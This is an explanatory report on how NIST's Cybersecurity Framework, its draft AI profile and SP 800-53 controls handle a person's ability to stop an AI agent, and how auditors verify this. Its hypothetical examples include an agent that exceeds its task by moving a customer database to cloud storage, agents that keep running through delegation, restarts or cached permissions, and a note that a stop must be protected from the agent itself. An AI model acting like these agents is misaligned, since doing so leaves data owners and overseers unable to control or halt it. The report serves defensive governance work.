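# Human override of AI agents in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and similar standards, and whether it can be audited

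## The NIST framework, AI agents and human override

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a list of security outcomes that organisations use to plan their defences and describe them to others. NIST released the current version, 2.0, in February 2024 for organisations of any size, in any sector or country (NIST, 2024). In the outcomes on access control, NIST names three kinds of thing whose identity needs to be verified: users, services and hardware. Organisations now also run AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools with limited supervision.

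An AI agent can do the wrong thing quickly, so the people responsible for it want a way to step in. A human override is any act by which a person blocks, halts, disables or takes over from an autonomous system. None of the outcomes in CSF 2.0 mentions human override, so anyone who wants to include it in a security programme based on the CSF has to fit it under the framework's very general outcomes.

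### Functions, outcomes and profiles

NIST sorts the outcomes at three levels. At the top are six Functions. GOVERN covers strategy, roles and policy. IDENTIFY is about knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, PROTECT about safeguards, and DETECT about finding attacks. RESPOND covers action on an incident and RECOVER the return to normal work. The Functions divide into 22 Categories and the Categories into 106 Subcategories, each with its own code. In PR.AA-05, for example, PR stands for PROTECT, AA for the Category on identity, authentication and access control, and 05 for one outcome in that Category. (The numbering has gaps because NIST moved some Subcategories when it revised version 1.1 and did not reuse their codes.)

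Under PR.AA-05, an organisation sets out in a policy who and what may access its systems, enforces and reviews that policy, and limits access to what the job needs. RS.MI-01, which belongs to RESPOND, reads "Incidents are contained". NIST expects the actions under RESPOND to be ready at all times, although they happen only when there is an incident. A way of stopping an agent also has to be ready at all times, although it may go unused for months.

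An organisation does not have to pursue all 106 outcomes. It chooses among them by writing profiles. A Current Profile describes the outcomes it achieves today and how far it achieves them, and a Target Profile describes the ones it wants. The organisation then plans how to close the gap between the two. For example, a company might record that its staff can isolate an infected laptop within an hour, and set a target of doing the same for an agent. A Current Profile is weak evidence of what an organisation achieves, though, because NIST lets it include outcomes it is only trying to achieve.

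A Community Profile is a shared baseline for organisations with a common interest. NIST has written them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, and in December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of one for AI, the Cyber AI Profile. The framework also has four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, which describe how rigorously an organisation manages its risks. Each organisation selects its own Tier, so the Tiers are not grades given by an assessor.

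### Outcomes, controls and binding requirements

An outcome is a result, and a control is a specific safeguard that helps to bring it about, such as those in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. To contain an incident, a team might cut a machine off from the network, disable an account or shut down a process, and each would need its own controls. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the outcomes as the "what" and the separate guidance as help for an organisation in working out the "how". Controls and Subcategories rarely match one to one, since a Subcategory may need many controls.

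*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer by two NIST staff members, uses a water pipe to compare design and performance standards. A design standard specifies the pipe's diameter and the gauge of its copper. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, but leaves the material to the manufacturer. A CSF outcome, like a performance standard, leaves the means open, but it has no equivalent of the pressure figure or the test. For example, "Incidents are contained" doesn't include a time limit or specify which systems count. Somebody has to supply those details before anyone can check whether an organisation meets the outcome.

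NIST is not a regulator, so the CSF is binding only when someone else requires it. Most organisations use it voluntarily, with two main exceptions: Executive Order 13800 made it mandatory for US federal agencies in 2017, and some companies require it of their customers or suppliers. Even where the CSF is mandatory, its outcomes are general, so a buyer who wants an agent to halt within ten seconds has to specify that in the contract.

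NIST does not certify or endorse products, services or implementations that follow the CSF, and it has no plans for a programme to assess them. In an older set of answers, it encouraged the private sector to work out its own needs for such assessment. A private firm can therefore assess a company against the CSF and issue its findings, but it does so on its own authority.

### What an agent does that an account or a script does not

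Suppose a server keeps running out of disk space. The administrator's user account can move and delete files, but it does nothing until she logs in. She could write a nightly script that deletes log files older than thirty days. The script runs without her, but she can read it beforehand and know which files it will delete.

She could instead give an agent the same access and tell it to keep a fifth of the disk free. On Monday the agent deletes old logs. On Tuesday no old logs are left, so it looks for the largest files, finds a copy of a customer database, infers from the dates that nobody uses it, and starts moving it to a cloud storage service that the account can reach. Nobody specified that step, but every permission check passes because the account has the right to move files.

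Tighter permissions would have helped and are the first thing to try. But permissions strict enough to prevent every bad choice would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. Within whatever the permissions allow, the agent still chooses steps that no person has reviewed.

NIST has no immediate plans to change the framework's outcomes to address AI, and points to existing ones that apply. For example, an organisation can list its AI software in its inventory, patch the systems that run it, monitor the risks of AI tools from suppliers, and train its staff. These measures are sensible, but they treat AI like any other software, and none of these examples concerns stopping a system while it is running.

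### Four acts of override

The administrator could intervene on that Tuesday in four ways, and they leave her in quite different positions.

1. She can approve actions beforehand. The agent proposes to move the database copy and waits for her answer. If she refuses, the file stays where it is. This costs her attention at every request, and it protects her only if the request tells her enough to see that the file holds customer data.

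2. She can interrupt the run. The agent halts while the file is in transit and takes no further step. Half a file may now sit in cloud storage, and the agent still has its access, so a scheduler could start it again that night.

3. She can withdraw its access by disabling the account or revoking its credentials. The agent may go on running, but new requests fail once the systems it uses recognise the change. A transfer that the storage service has already accepted might still finish. If her nightly script uses the same account, it stops working too.

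4. She can take over the task. She brings the file back and frees the space by hand, for which she needs the skill and a reliable record of what the agent did. The disk goes on filling while she works.

The stop mechanism is what a person uses to halt a running agent, such as a button, a command, or a service that ends the process. The safe state is the condition the system must be in after a stop, chosen so that halting does no further harm. For the database copy, a sensible safe state would be that the original stays on the server until somebody has verified the transfer. Without such a rule, an interruption could leave no complete copy anywhere.

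A supplier who promises "human oversight" may mean any one of these acts. A product could ask for approval before every payment but give the customer no way to stop it during other work. Even an excellent stop button can't prevent a harmful action that finishes before anyone notices. A requirement for human override therefore has to specify which act it requires.

### Who assesses, and what they assess

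Demonstrating an override to somebody else is a separate task from having one, and is generally called conformity assessment. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, whose wording appears in NIST's *Conformity Assessment* entry, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A note to the definition adds that the result can be negative. The word "specified" matters for the CSF because an assessor cannot demonstrate that a company meets a requirement nobody has specified.

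NIST distinguishes between first-party assessors (the maker or supplier), second-party assessors (the customer or user) and third-party assessors (an independent body). For example, an agent's vendor might test the agent's stop mechanism and publish the result, a bank that buys the agent might repeat the test on its own systems, and an outside laboratory might run the test for both. When a company builds an agent for its own use, it is both maker and customer, so only an outsider can assess the agent independently.

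An assessor first gathers evidence and then makes a formal statement based on it, called an attestation. The evidence can come from testing, inspection or an audit. Carnahan and Phelps, following ISO/IEC 17000, describe an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining records and other information and assessing them objectively against requirements. An attestation is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. In StandardsPortal's table of roles, only third parties certify. ISO, which develops many of the standards, does not certify anyone and refers companies to outside certifiers.

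Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration generally suitable when a failure would do little harm, or when bad products can be penalized or removed from the market. It is hard to argue that a failure by an agent with access to customer data would do little harm. They also warn that a standard can be too narrow to provide the confidence it is meant to. A standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord can't establish that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element matters too. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents, for example by confirming that the stop button sends its signal without checking whether the agent's tools stop when they receive it.

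Certificates also differ in whether they cover a product or the way an organisation runs its affairs. The ENERGY STAR label on an appliance rests on independent certification of the product. The usual example of a management-system certificate is ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. The certifier checks the organisation's documented policies and procedures against the standard, within a stated scope, and audits on a continuing basis whether the organisation carries them out. A company could hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate while running an agent that falls outside its scope. Even for an agent within the scope, the certificate covers the company's management of security and does not guarantee that the agent halts on command.

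Either kind of certificate can go out of date, so certifiers repeat some of the original checks at intervals, which they call surveillance. For agents the interval could matter a lot, since a new model or tool may change how the agent behaves after a stop.

### Why NIST now writes "Super Intelligence"

Readers looking for NIST's work on AI will find two sets of names. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in reports, policy documents and correspondence. Agencies may keep the old wording in documents they had already issued, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

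NIST has followed the order in this way. In October 2026 it renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), its project to select and adapt SP 800-53 safeguards for AI. The project's page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The Cyber AI Profile is now the *Cyber SI Profile* on its project page, but the draft available there, NIST IR 8596, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. A search under only the old or only the new names will miss material.

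The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of artificial intelligence, and NIST's list of planned overlays includes one for "Predictive SI", so the new name does not signal more capable systems. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a machine that far outperforms people. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty provision. The meaning could still change, because the president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Below, "AI" stands for both names, except in titles.

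Anyone who has to write a human override into a security framework, or judge whether a company has one, still needs to know what NIST and similar bodies require of a person's power to stop an agent. They also need to know how much an auditor can establish about whether a company's claimed override works.

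## What the NIST framework and its AI profile ask for

None of the 106 outcomes in CSF 2.0 is about human override, so NIST's views on stopping an agent have to come from its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft goes through every Subcategory and adds advice where AI raises something new. It recommends limiting what an agent may do and requiring approval for some of its actions. It also recommends preparing to disable an agent, but nearly all of that advice is for AI that defends an organisation's network, and little of it covers agents that do the organisation's ordinary work.

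NIST's AI profile is an "initial preliminary draft", written by staff at NIST and the research organisation MITRE, and may change significantly. It is meant only to supplement a security programme that the organisation already has. It leaves "AI" undefined so that the text stays useful as the field changes. Its examples include automated and agentic systems, so agents are within its scope.

The Cyber AI Profile covers only cybersecurity. No attacker directed the agent that moved a customer database to cloud storage, but the move put confidential data at risk, so a security team could reasonably treat the case as its responsibility. It is harder to treat an agent that emails the wrong prices to a thousand customers as a security problem. The company would want to be able to stop both agents, probably by the same means, but the profile gives it a reason to build an override only for the first.

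### Three Focus Areas and three priorities

Megas and colleagues sort their advice into three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses and their data, suppliers and infrastructure. Defend covers using AI in the organisation's own cyber defence, for example to sort alerts or act against an attack. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

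A bank might run two agents, one that decides on customer refunds and one that watches the bank's network and blocks accounts that look hijacked. The refund agent comes under Secure. The network agent comes under Defend, and also under Secure because the bank has to protect it like any other AI system. A criminal's agent that looks for weaknesses in the bank's website comes under Thwart. The bank can't put an override on that agent, so Thwart has little bearing on human override.

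Each row of the draft's tables starts with a Subcategory and general considerations, followed by a column for each Focus Area. Where the writers see nothing specific to AI, they put "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

Each column also has a proposed priority. A 1 (High) marks outcomes to address first with the resources available, a 2 (Moderate) marks those to address next, and a 3 (Foundational) marks those that are generally important but less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that Foundational does not mean low. They also call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to change it to suit their own risks. Each priority applies to a whole Subcategory, so a 1 on the row for log records applies to logging as a whole and does not show how urgent any single piece of advice in that row is.

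### Limits and approvals under PROTECT

In PR.AA-01, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials. They present this as a way to track what the systems do. It also helps with human override, because a person can withdraw an agent's access without stopping other software only if the agent has its own account.

PR.AA-05 covers permissions. For all three Focus Areas, the profile advises applying least privilege to agents, which means granting an agent only the permissions its role requires. Under Secure, it adds that AI systems may need their own policies because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways. Under Defend, it recommends reviewing agents' privileges periodically, as for other privileged accounts. Under PR.AA-02, it also suggests tying defensive AI's access to a context and a time. For example, a credential that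 expires after an hour ends an agent's access even if everybody has forgotten about the agent. These are good measures that limit the need for an override, but they don't provide one because no person steps in.

The guidance on approval comes closer. Some agents can write and run their own code, and in PR.PS-05, under Secure, Megas and colleagues advise that in most applications the organisation should curtail this ability, sandbox it (confine the code to an isolated environment), make it subject to approval and monitoring, or forbid it. This is the only PROTECT entry on approving an agent's actions that applies to ordinary agents such as the bank's refund agent. But approval is only one of the options, the entry doesn't specify that a person gives it, and it covers only the running of code. The agent with the full disk could have moved the database with a tool it already had, which the entry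 doesn't cover.

PR.IR-01, on unauthorised access to networks, has the clearest reference to a person. The advice under Defend is to require "human approval or policy-based checks" for network changes that an AI system initiates and for the system's use of privileges. Because either is enough, a bank could follow this advice with an automated rule that rejects any change to the firewall outside working hours, and no person would ever see a request. Under Secure, the advice in the same row is only to restrict agents' access according to least privilege and the organisation's risk strategy.

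Human review also appears in PR.PS-04, which covers log records, again under Defend. The AI scans the logs for anomalies and a person confirms what it finds. This is a useful check on the AI's conclusions, but the reviewer doesn't block anything because the logged events have already happened.

Megas and colleagues do not name a way to halt a running agent in any of the 22 PROTECT rows. The closest they come is recommending automated failover to a trusted version of a defensive model, in PR.IR-03. Failover replaces a faulty model so that the defence continues, and it needs no human decision. In PR.PS-06 they recommend blocking the deployment of defensive AI if its safety or quality drops, but that control applies only before release. The references for PR.IR-02, a row about environmental threats, include PE-10, the emergency shutoff control from SP 800-53. It is listed there because of NIST's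 general mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53, and nobody selected it with agents in mind.

### Disabling an agent

The advice on disabling is spread across IDENTIFY and RESPOND. The bank would apply it to its network agent in roughly the following order. While planning its responses to risk, the bank defines the conditions under which it will disable the AI's autonomy (ID.RA-06). It then adds AI-specific containment procedures to its incident response plan, for which Megas and colleagues again give disabling a model's autonomy as the example (ID.IM-04). If an attacker takes over the agent, the bank rapidly disables its autonomy or privileges and returns it to a validated, trusted state (RS.MI-01). For recovery, the bank needs triggers for rolling back an AI component (RS.MA-05). Before declaring operations back to normal, it verifies that the restored system has no remaining damage and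 performs as expected (RC.RP-05). High rates of human override should also prompt the bank to look for improvements (ID.IM-03).

A security team could build on this outline, but its entries are all under Defend, so it applies to the bank's network agent and not to its refund agent.

The table gives the priorities for the rows that bear most directly on override. "General" means that the advice applies across Focus Areas.

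| Subcategory | Advice that bears on override | Where it stands | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 | A person is responsible for an AI system's actions | General | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GV.PO-01 | Rules on human review of defensive AI | Defend | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OV-03 | Measuring override rates | Defend | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.RA-06 | Conditions for disabling autonomy | Defend | 3 | 2 | 1 |
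| ID.IM-03 | Override rates as feedback | Defend | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ID.IM-04 | Disabling autonomy in containment plans | Defend | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PR.AA-05 | Least privilege for agents | General | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.PS-04 | Human review of log findings | Defend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PR.PS-05 | Limits on running code, or approval for it | Secure | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.IR-01 | Human approval or policy checks for network changes | Defend | 2 | 2 | 1 |
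| RS.MA-05 | Triggers for rolling back an AI component | Defend | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| RS.MI-01 | Rapid disabling of a compromised agent | Defend | 2 | 3 | 2 |

None of the rows about disabling has a priority of 1 under Secure or Defend. A bank that worked through the priorities in order would write policies and assign responsibilities for its network agent well before it worked out how to disable the agent. It would do better to give RS.MI-01 a higher priority, which the draft allows.

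For the refund agent, the bank has to read the Secure column of RS.MI-01. There, Megas and colleagues write that containment matters more than before because incidents started by AI can move faster than people, but that the containment methods "remain the same". There is a fair case for this view, since the usual containment steps will generally stop whatever was running, whether a script or a model chose the next action.

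The agent may have passed part of its task to another agent with its own credentials, or a scheduler may start it again in the night. Responders who have mostly dealt with infected laptops may not check for either. Megas and colleagues seem to recognise this kind of problem in ID.IM-04, where they note under Secure that incidents involving AI have specific response procedures. Their first example is to reduce a model's access to data, tools or networks, which is the closest they come to a way to stop ordinary agents. The two rows are consistent if the new procedures use existing methods, but then the organisation has to write those procedures itself.

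The wording under Defend also leaves a lot open. Megas and colleagues don't define "disabling autonomy", and their glossary will come only in later drafts. The phrase could mean ending the agent's process, or it could mean leaving the agent running but making it ask before each action, which would be approval rather than interruption. "Rapidly" has no time limit. "Compromised" suggests an attack, so an agent that makes a bad choice without any attacker might not qualify. RS.MI-01 also doesn't require a person to do the disabling. If monitoring software shut the agent down by itself, the bank would have followed the advice without having a human override.

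### Responsibility, authority and override rates

The GOVERN rows are more helpful on who should be able to intervene. The general advice in GV.RR-02 is that an organisation should make a human responsible for an AI system's actions, which covers both the refund agent and the network agent. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues add that the organisation should assign responsibilities for actions such as automated blocking. In GV.RR-01, they add that it should identify the leaders who approve and oversee what defensive AI does.

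However, a manager may be answerable for the refund agent and still lack the permissions to shut it down at night. GV.RR-03 partly addresses this with general advice that staff should have sufficient authority and resources to manage the organisation's AI systems. Together, the two rows support giving the responsible person the power to stop the agent. Megas and colleagues don't say this explicitly, so a company that wants this rule should put it in its own profile.

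For defensive AI, the AI profile also asks for policies that provide for human review before anyone makes a risk decision (GV.PO-01). GV.OC-05 adds human checks and confidence thresholds, which indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. The same row also advises preparing guardrails and backup plans in general, because AI output is unpredictable. A person needs a backup plan to take over an agent's task. If the bank switches off its network agent, for example, somebody has to watch the network in the meantime. The profile allows for this gap in RC.CO-03, which suggests telling stakeholders how long it will take to re-enable automated defences.

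GV.OV-03 is the only GOVERN row that lists numbers to measure. Its advice under Defend is to evaluate performance by precision, recall and human override rates. For the bank's network agent, precision is the share of its proposed blocks that are correct, and recall is the share of hijacked accounts it catches. The override rate could be the share of proposed blocks that analysts reject, although Megas and colleagues give no formula.

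An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. A low rate may mean that the agent is nearly always right, or that tired analysts approve whatever it proposes. The other measures help distinguish these cases. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 blocks in a month with a precision of 90 per cent, and the analysts reject 1 per cent. Then 100 of the proposals were wrong, but the analysts rejected only 10, so at least 90 wrong blocks went through. In ID.IM-03, Megas and colleagues single out high override rates as a reason to look for improvements, but in this example the low rate is the warning sign. The rate of rejected proposals also doesn't show whether the bank could halt the agent altogether, which it might need to do once a year or never.

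The early IDENTIFY rows contain nothing on stopping an agent, but several describe information a person would need to do it. In ID.AM-02, under Defend, the AI profile recommends an inventory that includes agents, keys, integrations and permissions, which shows what a stop has to cover. The profile acknowledges that keeping this inventory is difficult because suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing products. In ID.AM-03, under Secure, it recommends keeping the network traffic of the organisation's AI tools separate from that of its staff, its ordinary automated processes and the outside world. Together with the advice in DE.CM-01 to log AI traffic separately, this makes it easier to see whether a person or an AI system caused an event, and so whether stopping an agent would help.

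Two other IDENTIFY rows under Secure are relevant. In ID.RA-03, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to consider the uncertainties of autonomous behaviour alongside other threats, and note that some systems can run arbitrary code. This gives some support for including an agent's own bad choices in a risk assessment, even when there is no attacker. In ID.RA-07, they warn that the effects of changing a model can be difficult or impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. A successful test of a stop is therefore weak evidence that the stop will still work after the company changes the model.

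### MANAGE 2.4 in the AI Risk Management Framework

Another voluntary NIST framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from 2023, covers the responsible use of AI in general, including cybersecurity. One of its outcomes, MANAGE 2.4, concerns superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems, which is closer to human override than anything in the CSF. This outcome isn't limited to AI that defends a network, so it would apply to the refund agent. It would also apply to the agent that emails wrong prices, because the AI RMF covers more than security.

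Like the CSF outcomes, MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF leaves the company to decide the time limit, the safe state and the test. A security team may also never come across it, because the AI profile's row on containment doesn't mention it. The profile (Megas et al.) lists references for each Subcategory but leaves the AI RMF for a future version because NIST is revising it. A company can make the link itself by listing MANAGE 2.4 next to RS.MI-01 in its Target Profile. The company should record which edition of the AI RMF it used, since the revision could change the wording or the numbering.

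### Whether a stop belongs under PROTECT or RESPOND

Megas and colleagues put disabling an agent under RESPOND and planning for it under IDENTIFY. A company that writes its own profile has to decide whether to follow them or list disabling under PROTECT, as a safeguard.

The main argument for putting a stop mechanism under PROTECT is that it has to be set up before an incident. It needs its own credentials, a route to every tool the agent uses, a safe state, and a person with permission to operate it, and nobody can arrange all this while an agent is copying a database. The placement also affects what an assessor will look at. RESPOND covers actions taken on a detected incident, so if the company hasn't had one, an assessor checking containment under RS.MI-01 may find only a plan. If the stop is listed under PROTECT, the assessor can ask to see it work on any day.

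RESPOND also begins rather late for this purpose. Under DE.AE-08, an organisation declares an incident when events meet criteria it has defined. An administrator who notices her agent copying a large file doesn't yet know whether this is an incident, an error or sensible housekeeping. She should be able to stop the agent before she classifies the event.

On the other hand, incident responders are the people most likely to stop an agent outside working hours. They know how to preserve evidence and whom to notify, but they work from the response plan, so they may not know the stop exists if it appears only in a list of safeguards. RESPOND also arguably covers the mechanism already, because NIST expects response actions to be ready at all times. On that reading, a company that can't currently stop its agent doesn't achieve RS.MI-01, even if it hasn't had an incident.

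That last argument is correct in principle, but an assessor who works through the rows one at a time can easily miss the expectation of readiness, because it applies to the Function as a whole and does not appear in the wording of RS.MI-01. If a company had to choose a single place, PROTECT would be safer.

It doesn't have to choose, though, because it can list the mechanism under PROTECT, its use under RS.MI-01 and the authority to use it under GV.RR-02. Within PROTECT, the best fit is probably PR.IR-03, which covers mechanisms for resilience "in normal and adverse situations". The fit is imperfect because two of the draft's main examples there, backups and failover, keep a service running, while a stop interrupts one. PR.AA-05 suits withdrawing access, but a process that already has the data it needs could continue without any permissions.

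When the stop is split over several rows, the platform team may be responsible for the mechanism, the incident team for using it, and a manager for authorizing its use. Each may assume that somebody else has tested it from end to end. The company can avoid this by making one person responsible for that test.

### Where the draft stands

Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held a workshop on it in January. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists key themes including governance challenges, the stability of the profile over time, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and the need for consistent terms. Participants also discussed opportunities for AI in defence and ideas for more specific guidance, such as use cases. Human override is not among the themes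 in the report's abstract, though consistent terms would help with phrases like "disabling autonomy".

NIST held three online working sessions in the spring, on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May, about the elements of the profile, its technical content and its usability. The first of them could affect how the final version treats a stop. In the slides for that session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the organisers report that commenters wanted clearer definitions of the priorities and a clearer account of how NIST had arrived at them. They then offer four options:

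1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for activities that an organisation should address first.
3. Rank each Subcategory by how far the considerations for AI differ from those of traditional cybersecurity.
4. Drop the priorities altogether.

The third option would probably be bad for human override. Under Secure, containment methods stay the same in the draft, so RS.MI-01 would presumably rank near the bottom for ordinary agents, even though the writers consider containment more important when an incident moves faster than people can respond. Dropping the priorities would do less harm, because the advice would remain.

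At the same session, NIST asked participants about the use and meaning of "standard cybersecurity practices apply", the phrase in the Secure column of RS.MI-01. If NIST replaced it there with a list of the practices that stop an agent and a note on what to check afterwards, most of the gap for ordinary agents would close.

After the spring sessions, the status on NIST's project page was still "Reviewing Comments". NIST's roadmap still includes an initial public draft, another public workshop, possibly a second public draft, and a final version. NIST also plans a control overlay for agentic AI. Until the final version appears, a contract or policy that relies on the Cyber AI Profile should cite the December 2025 draft by date and quote the advice it uses. The Subcategory codes belong to CSF 2.0 and should stay the same, but the advice and priorities attached to them may change.

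## Choosing controls that let a person stop an agent

A company whose profile includes the ability to stop an agent still needs controls to implement it. Companies usually look for these in NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its closest equivalent to a stop button is PE-10, a switch that cuts the power. Other controls withdraw an agent's access or respond automatically when something fails. None of these alone lets a person halt an agent mid-task and leaves the work in a safe state, so a company has to combine several controls and write part of the requirement itself.

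### From an outcome to a control

Suppose a bank wants to achieve RS.MI-01, "Incidents are contained", for its refund agent. It starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls (PL-10 in the catalogue). NIST provides baselines for federal systems, and an agency picks one after considering how much harm a loss or compromise of the system could do. A private company can use the same baselines. The bank then tailors its baseline under PL-11 by working out which controls apply, replacing those that don't suit the system, adding any that are missing, and filling in the values that the controls leave blank.

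Many controls have such blanks, known as parameters. PE-10 has two, one for the equipment the switch shuts off and one for the switch's location. Tarleton State University's *PE-10* has "data centers" in both. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires the switch to be near more than one exit of the IT area, with a label and a cover to prevent accidental use, according to Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the FedRAMP text. Both versions satisfy PE-10, but an assessor would look for different things in each. Neither has a time limit, because PE-10 has no blank for one.

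The bank records its choices in a system security plan (PL-2). The plan defines the system's components, describes how the system depends on others, names the people with roles in running it, and gives reasons for the tailoring. NIST expects enough detail, including the parameter values, for an implementation that is "unambiguously compliant with the intent of the plan". For the refund agent, the components would include the payment tool, any other agents it passes work to, and the scheduler that starts it each morning. If the bank leaves out the scheduler, a stop could comply with the plan and the scheduler would still restart the agent the next morning.

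### PE-10 and its limits

PE-10 requires an organisation to be able to shut off power to the equipment it has specified in an emergency, to place the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and to protect them from unauthorised use. NIST intends the control mainly for data centres, mainframe rooms and areas with computer-controlled machinery.

This is a human override because a person operates the switch. It is already listed under PROTECT, as a reference for PR.IR-02. Megas and colleagues add nothing specific to AI for that subcategory under Secure or Defend, but the listing is a modest precedent for putting a software stop under PROTECT too.

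However, a power switch is a poor way to stop the refund agent. If the bank rents the model from a supplier, the model runs on computers the bank can't switch off. If the bank hosts everything itself, cutting the power also stops whatever else runs on those servers, and a refund that the payment service has already accepted still goes out. The bank also can't control what state the work is left in.

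The next control in the catalogue, PE-11, deals with part of that last problem. Under it, an organisation provides an uninterruptible power supply so that, if the mains fails, the system can shut down in an orderly way or move to long-term backup power. An orderly shutdown therefore needs its own equipment, and an agent likewise needs code to finish or reverse a half-done step. Backup power can also keep the machines running after someone cuts the power at a badly placed switch.

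Aerospace Corporation's *PE-10*, from a catalogue of security measures for space systems, includes a sample requirement that a spacecraft provide two independent and unique command messages to deactivate a fault-tolerant capability. At least some engineers therefore already apply PE-10 to commands when nobody can reach a physical switch.

Requiring two messages makes an accidental or malicious shutdown harder, but it also slows down a legitimate one. Stopping the refund agent by mistake makes some customers wait longer for their money, so one command from one authorised person should be enough. An attacker would gain by switching off the bank's network agent, so a second confirmation may be worth the extra seconds there.

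### Controls that cut access or respond to failure

Six other controls bear on stopping an agent. The table compares them with PE-10.

| Control | Who or what triggers it | What it halts | What it misses in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-10, emergency shutoff | An authorised person at a switch | Everything on the equipment that loses power | Work on other organisations' computers |
| AC-2, account management | An administrator or an automated rule | New use of the agent's account | Access already granted, and other accounts |
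| AC-17(9), disconnecting or disabling remote access | A person or an automated rule | Connections from outside | An agent running inside the network |
| IR-4(5), automatic disabling | Software that detects a violation | The system | Harmful steps that break no rule |
| CP-12, safe mode | Conditions defined in advance | All but a restricted set of operations | Bad choices that don't meet the conditions |
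| SC-24, failing in a known state | A failure | Nothing by itself, but it fixes the state afterwards | An agent that works properly and chooses badly |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | A failure | Whatever the procedure specifies | An agent that works properly and chooses badly |

Disabling the agent's account under AC-2 is probably the easiest of these to set up, because companies already do it for staff who leave. How well it works depends on when the agent's tools check permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cybersecurity agencies wrote together, describes a customer-support agent whose tools check access only at start-up. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent continues to rely on the cached decisions. The same weakness would keep an administrator from stopping the agent by disabling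 its account, because the tools wouldn't check its access again. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request, through a central decision point, and using credentials that expire when the job is complete.

Some agents can create sub-agents to do part of the work, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these chains of delegation. They advise organisations to keep a registry of authorised agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. Any delegation without prior approval should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. With those records, an administrator can find every account she needs to disable.

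Unlike PE-10, AC-17(9) has a time limit, which the organisation sets. NIST also lists it, along with an enhancement of AC-2 on disabling accounts, among the controls that an organisation might manage centrally. One team could then cut off access to many systems, which would help when nobody knows which system an agent has reached. But AC-17(9) is about remote access, so it would suit an agent that a supplier hosts and connects to the bank over the internet, and would do little about one running on the bank's own servers.

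IR-4(5) and CP-12 respond to conditions defined beforehand. They may act sooner than a person could, but they are not human overrides because no person decides to stop the agent.

SC-24 and SI-17 both start from a failure, so they fit agents awkwardly. The agent that moved a customer database to cloud storage, for example, had not failed in the ordinary sense. But a company can still use both controls by choosing what counts as a failure. Under SC-24, the bank could count a human stop as a failure and specify the safe state that follows, such as every refund being either complete or cancelled. Under SI-17, it could count losing contact with the supervisor as a failure, so that the agent halts if the supervisor can no longer stop it.

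The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar default, in which agents stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer "in uncertain scenarios". This is sensible, but it works only if the uncertainty is detected. The same agencies note that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, not to identify questions beyond their knowledge. An agent may therefore fail to detect its uncertainty and continue, so the company should write its own list of situations in which the agent has to halt, and have other software enforce it.

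Searching the catalogue for "override" turns up two controls that let a person bypass a safeguard but not stop an agent: AC-3(10), an audited override of access controls, and SI-10(1), a manual override for checks on input data. SI-7(16), which limits how long a process can run without supervision, is more useful. Most stops leave the agent running until a person intervenes, but this limit ends the run unless a person is supervising it.

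For the refund agent, the bank could reasonably select AC-2, with a separate account and a permission check at every payment; SC-24 for the safe state; and PE-10 as a last resort on its own servers. It would still lack a command that halts the agent's process and everything the agent has started. PL-11 allows organisations to add controls, so the bank can write this one itself. The three parts of PE-10 make a good outline, because a software stop also needs to define what it covers, be accessible to the right people, and be protected from everyone else, including the agent, which should not have permission to change or disable it.

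### How an assessor checks a stop

The companion volume, SP 800-53A, sets out procedures for assessing the controls. Assessors can examine documents, records, equipment or activities; interview the people who run or rely on the control; or test the control by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. SP 800-53A suggests material for each method, but assessors choose how much of it to use, so a finding that a control is satisfied doesn't prove that anybody tested it.

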